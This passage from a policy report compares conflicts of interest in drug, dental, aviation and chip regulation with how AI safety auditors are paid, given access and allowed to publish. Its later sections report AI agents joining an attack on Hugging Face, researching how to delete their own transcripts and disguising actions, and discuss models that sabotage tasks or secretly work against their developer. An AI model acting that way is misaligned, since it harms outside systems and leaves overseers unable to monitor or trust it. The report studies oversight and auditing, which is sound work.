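| New "black-box" warning, the FDA's most serious | 4.4 | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| Manufacturer discontinued at least one form of the drug | 3.3 | 1.5 to 7.5 |

An odds ratio of 5.5 is large. If 2% of other drugs had to be withdrawn, it would mean that about 10% of drugs approved just before a deadline did too. But withdrawals are rare, so the estimate is very imprecise, and the confidence interval would put that 10% anywhere from about 3% to 36%.

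In a letter to the journal, FDA staff objected that the study had misclassified some drugs and that the agency's records did not support the result. Carpenter and his co-authors published a corrected analysis and stood by their main conclusion. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), a later study by Carpenter and other colleagues, again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline.

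The best independent support comes from Downing and colleagues (2017), who followed 222 new drugs and biological treatments that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. About a third later had a safety problem that led to a withdrawal, a black-box warning or an FDA safety alert. Those approved close to a deadline had such problems at 1.9 times the rate of the others, with a confidence interval of 1.19 to 3.05. This estimate is smaller than the 2008 estimates but much more precise.

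Deadlines may not have caused all of this difference. A drug with worrying trial results takes longer to review, so it's more likely to still be under review when the deadline comes. Downing and colleagues also found fewer safety problems among drugs that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days, which suggests that easy cases finish early. Drugs approved just after a deadline are a useful comparison because they should be at least as difficult to review as those approved just before it. If they turn out safer, haste is the likelier explanation.

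Even if rushed reviews make drugs less safe, the fees may not be what causes the rush. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that regulators in several countries approve more drugs in December, at the end of each month and before big holidays, and that these drugs have more adverse effects. Companies don't pay the FDA to meet these dates, so reviewers evidently rush even when no money depends on a deadline. A regulator funded entirely by taxes could therefore make the same mistakes if politicians gave it the same deadlines.

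Faster review also has benefits. Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that earlier access to drugs under the fee law saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, while drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons took away at most about 56,000. Congress has kept the fees but tried to reduce the harm. In 2007 it gave the FDA power to order safety studies and new warnings after approval, and since 2012 the review clock for most new drugs has started two months later. Downing's study can't show whether the extra time helped, because all the drugs in it predate the change.

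### Professional boards: competitors who hold the licence

Six of the eight members of North Carolina's Board of Dental Examiners had to be practising dentists elected by the state's dentists. The board licensed dentists and could act against people who practised without a licence. In the early 2000s, salons and mall kiosks began whitening teeth for less than dentists charged. Dentists complained to the board, mostly about the low prices and seldom about harm to customers. Starting in 2006, the board sent at least 47 letters ordering these businesses and their suppliers to stop, and it also warned shopping malls about them. Most of the dentists who served on the board in those years earned substantial fees from whitening.

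The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) charged North Carolina's dental board with breaking competition law. The board replied that it was immune because it was a state agency. In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled against the board by six votes to three. The court held that a board controlled by people who work in the occupation it regulates is immune only if the state actively supervises it. The supervisor must be able to veto or change the board's decisions, and can't itself compete in the market.

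The ruling addressed the conflict but did not remove it. States could give practising professionals fewer seats, or keep them and add a supervisor. Mississippi, for example, created a commission of its governor, attorney general and secretary of state in 2017 to review new rules from its boards. Elected officials have no reason to protect dentists' income, but they also know little about dentistry and may approve whatever the board proposes. *Foxes at the Henhouse* (Allensworth, 2017) found that state laws still required a majority of practising professionals on about 85% of occupational boards. There is little evidence on whether supervision has changed what boards decide.

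The effects of licensing itself are better known. A White House review, *Occupational Licensing* (2015), found that stricter licensing was associated with higher prices in 9 of 11 studies, but with better quality in only 2 of 12. Kleiner and Krueger (2013) estimated that having a licence is associated with about 18% higher wages. Some of that difference may reflect skills that a survey wouldn't capture.

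Kleiner and Kudrle (2000) studied the quality of dentistry more directly, by looking at the teeth of new Air Force recruits from different states. Recruits from states with tougher dental licensing had no better teeth, although dental care in those states cost more. But licensing can improve quality in some cases. Anderson and colleagues (2020) found that early US laws requiring licences for midwives reduced deaths among mothers. A licence is more likely to help when untrained practitioners can do serious harm and customers can't tell who they are.

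### Boeing's delegated certification

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify that an aircraft's design is safe before airlines can fly it. It has never had enough engineers to check everything, so federal law lets it delegate work to the manufacturers' own staff. At Boeing, roughly 1,500 employees could approve designs and tests on the FAA's behalf, while about 45 FAA staff oversaw them. Boeing paid its employees' salaries and decided on their promotions, but they were supposed to act for the government when they approved something.

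Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that it was too high. Boeing had strong commercial reasons to present the MAX as little different from earlier 737s. According to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* (2020) on the aircraft, Boeing had agreed to cut its price to Southwest Airlines by $1 million a plane if pilots needed simulator training, which would total $200 million on an order of 200 planes.

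The committee also published a 2016 Boeing survey of employees who did delegated work for the FAA. Of those who answered, 39% said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. The second figure suggests that formal complaints would understate the problem. But the survey covered all of Boeing's delegated work, and employees who felt pressure didn't necessarily give in to it, so the results don't show how many unsafe designs were approved.

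It also does not show that delegation caused the crashes. Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement with prosecutors that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, so an FAA engineer who personally reviewed every document could still have been misled. The FAA had also delegated work to manufacturers throughout the preceding decade, when US airlines went nine years without a passenger dying in an accident. The strongest argument against delegation is the narrower one that it left the FAA with few people who understood MCAS well enough to notice what was missing.

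Congress kept delegation but tried to protect the employees who do the delegated work. Under the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020, the FAA must individually approve each new employee for this role and assign its own advisers to them. Managers who interfere with the work can face fines. In 2021 the FAA interviewed 32 of the Boeing employees in this role, and about a third still described pressure or obstacles to acting independently. In 2024 an expert panel ordered by Congress found that Boeing's changes had reduced the opportunities for retaliation but hadn't eliminated them, particularly in pay and layoff decisions.

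In 2019 the FAA also stopped letting Boeing issue the final safety certificates for individual 737 MAX planes. It restored part of that power in September 2025, and the two began issuing certificates in alternate weeks. If Boeing's inspectors find far fewer faults in their weeks than the FAA does in its own, the agency will know that something is wrong. This comparison is better evidence than a survey because both sets of inspectors check planes from the same factory.

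### How far each comparison fits compute licensing

| Older regime | What compute licensing shares with it | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Offshore oil royalties | The government earns money only from activity it allows | Customs officers collect the chip duty, not BIS; the government owns the seabed but not the chips |
| Drug-review fees | The same large companies apply again and again and want quick answers | BIS may not charge applicants a fee; drug makers pay even when the FDA refuses them |
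| Dental board | A supplier judges companies that compete with it | The dentists acted together through a state agency; OpenAI and Nvidia mostly act alone |
| Boeing's delegated staff | A company checks a product or customer that it profits from approving | Boeing's staff formally acted for the FAA; Nvidia's staff work only for Nvidia |

Oil licensing looks like the closest comparison, but its main reform would change nothing for the H200. The only part of the 2010 split that has survived is the separation of revenue collection from licensing, which chip licensing has had from the start. Any pressure to approve chip sales for the money would come from political leaders above both BIS and the customs service, and Carrigan's account of MMS suggests that reorganizing agencies does little to reduce such pressure.

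The FDA is a more useful model if Congress lets BIS charge for every application, approved or not. But the deadline studies suggest that lawmakers should be careful about what they promise companies in exchange for the fee.

The dental board case shows why suppliers shouldn't run a body that checks compute customers for the whole industry. The Supreme Court's rule wouldn't apply directly to such a body, because it concerns boards that claim a state's immunity from competition law. Competition law usually gives a single company more freedom than a supplier-run body to choose its customers, including when it cuts off a competitor, as OpenAI planned to do with Cursor.

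Boeing's delegated staff had more protection than the people who check data centres for Nvidia. They owed a formal duty to a regulator that could reject them, and by 2020 a law prohibited interference with their work, yet some still reported pressure. A chip seller's compliance officers have no comparable status. However, their employer has more room to be strict than Boeing did, because it can refuse one customer and sell to another, while Boeing had a single 737 MAX programme to certify.

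The evidence from the four regimes also differs in how well it can establish cause. Investigators of the oil spill and the crashes could trace who approved what, but they had only one spill and two crashes with the same cause to study, and no similar agency without the conflict for comparison. Studies of occupational licensing compare many states and trades, which makes their results on prices fairly reliable. But most of them measure the effect of requiring a licence, which might raise prices even if nobody from the trade sat on the licensing board. The drug studies come closest to isolating a single pressure, because the same agency reviewed hundreds of similar products at different distances from a deadline. They are still weaker evidence of cause than experiments on auditors, in which researchers decide at random who faces the conflict.

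Researchers could run a version of the drug study on chip licences. Federal rules generally give agencies 90 days to decide on an export licence application or escalate it, though the clock can stop during that time. If BIS published the dates of its decisions and later recorded which shipments were diverted, researchers could see whether approvals cluster before the deadline and whether chips approved then are more likely to end up with smugglers. They could also compare chips subject to the 25% duty with licensed chips that aren't. Both studies would require BIS to find out where the chips went.

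## How AI auditors are chosen and paid

AI developers usually choose their own auditors and negotiate each contract in private. No US federal law requires them to hire an auditor. In September 2026 Anthropic appointed the consulting company Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic with access similar to an employee's. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire (Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). Both developers chose their own evaluators, although they were under political pressure after their models broke into other organisations' systems.

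### Who does the work and who pays for it

Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that specialised non-profits and government institutes had only a few hundred full-time employees testing frontier AI. The UK AI Security Institute was the largest, with more than 100 technical staff. Commercial evaluators are growing quickly. CNBC (2026) reported that Vals AI, a start-up that tests how well models do industry-specific tasks, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round.

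| Organisation | Legal form | Known funding | Payment from developers it evaluates |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Non-profit | About $71 million in commitments over six months in 2026; $13.6 million in contributions in 2024 | Refuses money, accepts free use of models |
| Apollo Research | For-profit with a public mission | Fees, investors and some philanthropy | Generally asks for the market rate |
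| Accenture | Large consulting company | Its own business | Anthropic pays it directly |
| UK AI Security Institute | Government body | £66 million a year | None; the government funds it |

Brundage and colleagues give rough cost estimates for each AI Assurance Level (AAL), with "very high uncertainty". An AAL-1 audit might cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. AAL-3 and AAL-4 audits, which would need continuous access, could cost several million dollars a year.

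The AAL-2 estimate looks plausible compared with Apollo's work at OpenAI. Apollo is sending six evaluators for four months, according to a notice on the page for Apollo Research's *Apollo 18-Month Update* (2024). If each costs $400,000 a year in salary and overheads, the team would cost $800,000. A developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars can easily afford that, but for an evaluation organization with 20 employees, one such contract could cover much of its wage bill.

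Apollo Research charges for its work, and its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should earn a fair wage, as auditors in established industries do. Apollo refuses fees that depend on what it finds, and it takes no grants or investments from the companies it evaluates. Relying on donors also has drawbacks. At the end of 2024, Apollo was still looking for long-term donors, and its leaders were spending much of their time on fundraising (Apollo Research, 2024).

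*Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how OpenAI works with outside testers. According to a summary by Stan Ventures, OpenAI pays testers or subsidises their computing, and never ties payment to a favourable result. This rules out the crudest kind of influence, but a developer can still pay in full for a harsh report and then hire a different tester the next year.

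### When it pays to soften a report

An auditor that cares only about money will soften a report if the income it expects to lose by reporting honestly exceeds the penalty it expects for softening. The expected loss is the value of future work multiplied by the chance that an honest report would lose that work. The expected penalty is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance that someone discovers the softening.

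Suppose an auditor earns $1 million a year from a developer, expects five more years of work, and finds a serious fault. If it reports the fault plainly, there is a 50% chance that the developer will replace it, an expected loss of $2.5 million. If it softens the report, there is a 10% chance that it will be caught and have to pay a $10 million penalty, an expected loss of $1 million. Softening the report therefore leaves the auditor $1.5 million better off on average.

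| Version of the example | Expected income lost by honesty | Expected penalty for softening | Choice that pays more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | $2.5 million | $1 million | Soften |
| Non-renewable appointment | $0 | $1 million | Report honestly |
| 30% chance of detection | $2.5 million | $3 million | Report honestly |
| 30% chance of detection, but the auditor has only $3 million | $2.5 million | $0.9 million | Soften |
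| Original figures, counting only a 20% profit margin | $0.5 million | $1 million | Report honestly |

A non-renewable appointment works because the developer has no future contract to withhold, as long as it also can't end the current one early. But the auditor may still want work from other developers. If a harsh report halved its chance of winning a similar five-year contract elsewhere, the $2.5 million would be at risk again. Non-renewable appointments are therefore less useful if developers still pick their own auditors and prefer lenient ones.

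Better detection also deters auditors from softening reports, because the two choices break even at a 25% chance of discovery. A regulator could reach 30%, for example, by having a second team re-examine 40% of reports and catch three-quarters of the softened ones among them. But a large penalty doesn't deter an auditor that can't pay it. Many AI evaluators are small, so a regulator might have to require them to carry insurance, or ban offenders from auditing instead of fining them.

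Counting profit instead of revenue also changes the answer, because an auditor that loses a client no longer has to do the work. This matters less for a small organisation with specialists on its payroll, since it still has to pay them after losing the contract.

The model omits several motives. An auditor may care more about its mission than its income, or fear for its reputation. A developer may want to learn about faults before they cause an accident, and reward the auditor that finds them. In the model, auditors soften their findings deliberately, but Brundage and colleagues warn that bias towards a paying client can be unconscious. An auditor might sincerely decide that an ambiguous result doesn't belong in the summary. A penalty does little to deter someone who doesn't think they're doing anything wrong, but removing the payment would still help.

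An auditor with many clients depends less on each one. Brundage and colleagues note that other industries often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees. To stay below 15%, an auditor would need at least seven clients of equal size. The United States has barely that many leading AI developers, so a specialist would also have to work for smaller AI companies or take on work other than auditing. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit.

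### Shares, jobs and free computing

An auditor's staff can have financial interests that don't appear in its contract. Many frontier AI experts own shares in developers. If an evaluator owned $2 million of a developer's shares and a harsh report reduced their price by 5%, the evaluator would lose $100,000. Developers' former employees often can't sell their shares quickly, because many developers are still private companies.

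Apollo keeps anyone with a financial interest in a company out of that company's evaluation. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the developer but let other team members keep shares they disclose, because they worry that a complete ban would exclude too many experts. The weakness of this compromise is that a specialist who owns shares may be the only person on the team who understands a particular test.

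Staff also move between evaluators and developers. Miles Brundage worked at OpenAI before he founded AVERI, a non-profit that promotes independent AI audits. Paul Christiano founded the research centre that METR split off from, and has joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, which controls OpenAI. METR's founder wrote in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that METR has to hire people who might otherwise work for developers, and that developers' rapidly rising pay makes this difficult.

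An evaluator who hopes to work for a developer has a personal reason not to offend it, even if their employer refuses the developer's money. If the new job would pay $300,000 a year more, the evaluator could personally gain more from it than from any contract. A waiting period between the two jobs would reduce the temptation, but it would also discourage people from becoming evaluators. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting people who recently worked for a developer do narrow technical tasks on an audit, but not lead it.

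People who move from an AI developer to an evaluator aren't necessarily lenient. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now sits on Apollo's board, told NPR that AI companies "have all the bargaining power" over evaluators and called for laws requiring evaluations. A former employee may even be biased against the company they left.

Free computing can influence an evaluator much as cash does. METR has never accepted funding from AI companies, but it uses large amounts of free model access from them for its evaluations, research and engineering. If a developer's free access saved an evaluator $1 million a year, the evaluator would have as much to lose as the auditor in the example above. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), METR disclosed in a report that free access and its work with unreleased models give it an incentive to maintain "a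 cordial relationship with AI companies".

### Donors with ties to developers

METR does not accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies. Its founder had earlier said that it was open to such donations if they made up less than half of its funding and none came from senior decision-makers.

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. METR replies that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. Both can be right, because METR's reply doesn't cover investors in AI companies. Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first large funding round, is the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has recommended grants to METR.

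A donor with Anthropic shares might prefer METR to go easy on Anthropic, but could also gain from a harsh report on OpenAI. The second conflict is easy to overlook because a harsh report makes an evaluator look tough. METR has many donors, so it could probably keep operating without any one of them. Epoch AI, a non-profit that measures AI progress, relies more on a single funder. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a $22.7 million grant in October 2026 from Coefficient Giving, whose main backer, Dustin Moskovitz, was another early investor in Anthropic.

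Unlike METR, AVERI has accepted donations from employees of leading AI companies. Brundage described these donors as people who "know where the bodies are buried" and want more accountability, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. That may well be their motive, but if they still own shares in their employers, they would also benefit from an audit system that reassures customers cheaply. This financial interest matters less at AVERI, which campaigns for audits, than it would at an organisation that issues verdicts.

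### Other business with the auditee

Accenture already had a commercial relationship with Anthropic when it became Anthropic's evaluator. The two have run a joint business group since a deal in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The group helps companies adopt Anthropic's AI tools. If an alarming safety report discouraged those companies from adopting the tools, Accenture would lose consulting work as well as Anthropic's goodwill.

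On the day Anthropic announced the appointment, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter calling for evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". They said an evaluator should have no other significant commercial business with the developer, a test that Accenture appears to fail. NPR found that neither company's press release addressed the potential conflict.

Accenture's size makes it much less dependent on Anthropic than Apollo is on OpenAI. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in the work over five years. Even if Anthropic's whole $1 billion went to Accenture, it would come to $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. But the managers who run the Anthropic account may depend on it for their bonuses and promotions. Accenture also plans to do similar work for other developers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic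 moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*, and those developers will be watching how it treats its first client.

Apollo has begun to sell safety products. In January 2026, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors can weigh a public mission against profit. It raised money from investors to build tools that monitor AI agents, with frontier AI companies as its first customers. Apollo is also assessing whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect a model that was secretly working against the company. Finding that the safeguards would fail may help Apollo's own sales, while finding that they would work may please a potential customer, so it's hard to predict which way this would bias the report.

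To protect its mission, Apollo reserved one of its three board seats for a director independent of the company and its funders. Kokotajlo holds that seat. He can object to a decision that puts sales ahead of honest evaluation, and his resignation would embarrass the company, but the other two directors can outvote him.

Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, has a more unusual conflict. OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire declined. Mowshowitz counts the refusal in its favour, but Goodfire's owners still know that OpenAI, which Goodfire is assessing, might make them very rich. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire's work at OpenAI also includes debugging training runs, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. If Goodfire helps to fix a training run and then assesses the resulting model, it will be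 checking some of its own work.

### Selling insurance and writing standards

Insurers have a financial reason to want accurate audits, because they pay when something goes wrong. Suppose an insurer charges $200,000 to cover a developer for up to $10 million. If the chance of a full claim is 1%, the insurer expects to pay out $100,000 and make a profit. If the chance is 5%, it expects to pay out $500,000 and lose money. A lenient auditor who reported 1% when the true figure was 5% would lead the insurer to sell the policy at an expected loss of $300,000.

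An insurer only has to pay for damage up to the policy's limit, though. If the limit is $10 million and an accident could do $1 billion of damage, the insurer has no financial reason to care about the other $990 million. A company that sells both audits and insurance may also want clients to pass, because a client that fails can't buy the policy. The AI Underwriting Company sells insurance for AI agents and developed the standard against which auditors certify them. It also donates to AVERI, and two of its staff helped write the paper in which Brundage and colleagues suggest that insurers could pay for audits. The suggestion may still be good, but other insurers and auditors should also have a say in the standard.

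Evaluators often help to write the standards for their own work. The AI Evaluator Forum, whose founding members include METR, Transluce, SecureBio and AVERI, published AEF-1, a voluntary standard covering evaluators' access and independence. Evaluators know best what a proper test requires, but they could favour methods they already use, just as developers could when they help to draft safety standards.

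METR also helped to write rules for developers by prototyping the idea that a developer should strengthen its safeguards as its models become more capable. Many developers have since adopted policies based on this idea. When METR reviews one of them, it may be slow to notice any flaws in the idea itself. METR also earns a small part of its income by advising the European AI Office on how to assess the risk of losing control of AI. An auditor with no role in designing these methods could give a useful second opinion, but there are few auditors to choose from.

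### When the evaluator makes the mistake

An evaluator can cause an incident itself. Tests of hacking ability are especially risky because the evaluator gives a model tools and targets and must keep the model from reaching real systems. In 2026, an error by Irregular, a commercial company that tests models' hacking abilities, caused such an incident.

An evaluator in this position is the best source on what went wrong, but it has the most to lose by explaining it, because a frank account could lead to lawsuits and drive away clients. The developer may also prefer silence, or it may blame the evaluator to distract from its own failure to supervise the test. If their contract is confidential, the public may hear only the version that suits both.

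At a minimum, the evaluator should disclose what it got wrong, who was affected and whether it used the same faulty set-up in other tests. An evaluator that misconfigured one test may have done the same for several developers, so some of its published results might be wrong. It should also let another organisation investigate. METR has acted as an outside investigator for developers, and told CNBC that it took no payment from OpenAI for its report on the Hugging Face break-in. Nobody has a settled duty to investigate evaluators in the same way.

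### Using the auditee's model to audit it

Evaluators increasingly use AI to look for faults in transcripts, because there are too many transcripts for people to check. If the auditor uses the model it is auditing, or a closely related one, both may miss the same faults. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) argue in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* that an audit's independence should therefore depend on the technology it uses as well as on who pays for it.

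Suppose a model misses 20% of faults when it checks its own work, and an AI auditor also misses 20%. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only 4% of faults. If each misses a share *p* and their mistakes have correlation *ρ*, the share that both miss is *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*). In this example, the share rises to 12% when the correlation is 0.5, and to 20% when it is 1, because the auditor then catches nothing the model missed.

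Adding more copies of the same model as auditors helps little. If the correlation between auditors is 0.5, even an unlimited number of them provide no more information than two independent ones. Ghanem and Al-Bander also calculate that a conventional internal audit of an AI agent, done by a human team and a second agent from the same model family, would find just 5.9% of the faults it could in principle detect. This figure is illustrative because they chose the main inputs themselves, including the assumption that 90% of the second agent's misses share a cause with the first agent's.

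Free model access can make this problem worse. An evaluator with free credits for one developer's models saves money by using them to analyse that developer's transcripts. Using a rival's model instead might mean sending the developer's secrets to a competitor. An open-weight model run on the evaluator's own computers would avoid both problems, though it might be less capable. People can recheck the most important findings, but they may struggle with the same difficult cases as the AI.

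### Mission, scarcity and reputation

Many evaluators went into this work because they think advanced AI is dangerous, and non-profits have no shareholders. They are therefore less likely to deliberately soften their findings than the example suggests. But they still need money. Apollo became a for-profit company partly because it expected to struggle to meet demand as a non-profit. An organisation can also persuade itself that keeping a client serves its mission, because it can find fewer faults if it loses access to the developer's models. Developers can punish a critic by withdrawing that access without ending any payment.

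An evaluator's mission can also bias it toward overstating AI's risks, and donors who fear AI may give more after an alarming report. Having developers pay a normal fee could weaken that incentive, but it could also make evaluators more dependent on the companies they evaluate.

The shortage of experts is a better reason to tolerate some conflicts for now, because a strict ban on shares, recent jobs at developers and side businesses might leave too few people to do the audits. The shortage might justify letting a former OpenAI engineer help examine OpenAI's code, but it doesn't explain why a company with a large consulting business needs to evaluate its own business partner, or why evaluators couldn't publish a list of their financial ties.

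Reputation may be the most important protection, because clients have little reason to hire an auditor that nobody believes. Brundage and colleagues say that auditors' credibility depends almost entirely on the quality and integrity of their work. But auditors also have a reputation with clients to protect. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, described to CNBC an auditor's worry about publishing an unfavourable report: "Is my business going to dry up?" Concern for reputation did not prevent credit-rating agencies' failures before the 2008 financial crisis. A client sees a harsh report immediately, but the public can punish an auditor for a lenient one only if it eventually finds out.

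METR's work for OpenAI offers some encouraging evidence that a critical report doesn't always stop a company from choosing the same evaluator again. Three months after METR published its report on the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI chose METR again, to look for misbehaviour in its largest reinforcement-learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards). But politicians and the press were watching closely at the time, and OpenAI had already promised at the White House to let outsiders assess its safety controls. OpenAI might have chosen differently if nobody had been paying attention.

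## Developers' control over auditors' access and publication

An auditor that takes no money from a developer still depends on it, because nobody can examine an unreleased model without the developer's permission. The developer decides which version the auditor sees, for how long and with what tools. It can usually remove confidential details from the report, and it chooses whether to invite the auditor back. These powers can lead to a milder report even if the developer never asks for one, since limited access can prevent the auditor from finding faults.

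### From the contract to the report

OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research limits Apollo's assessment to certain claims, models and periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. If a model misbehaved a week before the agreed period, Apollo might never learn of it, and its report could still be accurate.

The developer then supplies a model, which may be a checkpoint, a copy saved during training. An auditor that tests only an early checkpoint may miss behaviour that later training adds. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that surveys AI companies, that outside testers received early checkpoints of its o3 model as well as candidates for the final release. Testers who have both can see whether the model got worse between them.

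Auditors also need time. METR said it had little time to test o3 compared with earlier models, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. Suppose a model sabotages one task in 1,000. An auditor with time to watch only 300 tasks has a 26% chance of seeing any sabotage, so it could honestly report that it found nothing. If it had time to watch 3,000 tasks, the chance would be 95%.

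For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR assessed several developers' most capable internal models. The assessment was not tied to a release, so no launch date could cut the tests short. But METR could publish non-public facts only with the developers' approval.

Employees can tell an auditor which records to ask for. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said in an interview that employees "help you find your blind spots" (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). If the developer chooses which employees the auditor interviews, it may leave out someone who knows about a failure.

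Finally, the developer reads a draft and asks for changes. By then the auditor may be hoping for access to the next model, so it has a reason to accept changes that the contract doesn't require.

### FrontierMath

A developer can also control what the public knows about its arrangement with an evaluator. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI introduced in November 2024 to measure AI models' progress. In December, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved about 25% of the problems, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Epoch disclosed only after this announcement that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, which some of the mathematicians who wrote them hadn't known. Epoch admitted that it should have been more open, and said its contract had barred it from disclosing the partnership until around o3's launch.

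A model that has trained on a problem may get it right without being able to solve new ones. OpenAI promised only verbally not to train on FrontierMath. As a check, Epoch planned to withhold from OpenAI the solutions to about 50 problems. A set that small can reveal only a large difference in scores. If a model scores 25% on the other problems, chance would typically move its score on those 50 by about six percentage points, so a score of 10% would look suspicious but 20% would not.

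In April 2025, Epoch tested the released version of OpenAI's o3 model and got a score of about 10%. OpenAI had tested a different version with more computing power, so this result doesn't show that OpenAI cheated, and no public evidence shows that it trained on the problems. But readers of the December announcement couldn't take OpenAI's role into account, and the model OpenAI tested wasn't the one that customers later received.

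### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated why OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that the work was unpaid, but a footnote adds that the team used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

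OpenAI first invited the team for two days. METR's first private report raised questions about how OpenAI had compiled the data, and its second pointed out gaps. The researchers evidently got better evidence because of these complaints. OpenAI invited them back after each report, for six days in total, and supplied more transcripts of what an agent did and the reasoning it wrote down.

They eventually had about 1,300 very long transcripts. Reading them all on site would have meant about 72 a day for each researcher, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong or missing key details, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

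OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. The agreed scope left out earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's planned fixes. The day before the team arrived, METR published an outline of what a thorough investigation would need. According to The Decoder, this included interviews with staff and a way to search training data for similar incidents. The report on Hugging Face explains in detail how roughly 700 agents came to join the attack, but the investigation could not establish how often OpenAI's models had behaved like this before or whether the fixes would work.

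METR was free to describe the general scope and terms of its work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30 of them to protect its intellectual property, and METR paraphrased others. METR says that, apart from redactions noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

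METR also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone after hearing from OpenAI. It wrote that it depends on good relationships with developers and worried that its report might discourage them from inviting investigators after the next incident. These considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting and redaction, though METR stands by its conclusions. This unusually frank admission is good evidence that an unpaid auditor can feel pressure, but someone would have to compare the drafts to find out how much the report changed.

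The published version included unfavorable findings, for example that agents had researched how to delete their own transcripts, and that about 7% of the transcripts METR checked contained actions an agent had successfully disguised.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, around the beginning of October 2026. Korbak had been its main technical contact for METR's investigation. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him verbally, without details, that it dismissed him over how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. Korbak believed that OpenAI dismissed him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

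Balesni gave a similar account in a post quoted in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He said OpenAI had told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied.

OpenAI disputes this, saying that all three had broken clear policies on sensitive information, that the breach of trust went beyond what they had described, and that it doesn't dismiss people for raising concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The Wall Street Journal's sources said the company had accused the three of giving confidential information to an outside safety organisation, as Mowshowitz recounts in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*.

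These accounts don't entirely conflict. OpenAI may have objected to the contact with METR because it thought the researchers had shared too much. OpenAI's statement didn't describe the information, so outsiders can't judge whether the researchers broke a reasonable rule. Either way, other employees now have a reason to say less to evaluators. Korbak and Balesni also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end its work with METR, but OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR six weeks later.

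A written record of what employees may share would protect both employees and their company. Either Korbak or OpenAI could have used one to show whether he had stayed within his instructions.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to

When Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to embed evaluators inside their companies, Altman said that OpenAI's would have "employee-like access".

Anthropic announced on 15 October that METR had begun to receive employee-level access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety, so it wants evaluators to see the evidence and publish their reasoning. It also says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate. A few days before the announcement, Reuters had reported that both developers wanted considerable control over what evaluators published. A source told Reuters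 that Anthropic had since become more flexible, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed a month later. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest public account of any of OpenAI's four agreements. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also describes Apollo's terms, and says Apollo's right to explain the limits on its work was an essential condition.

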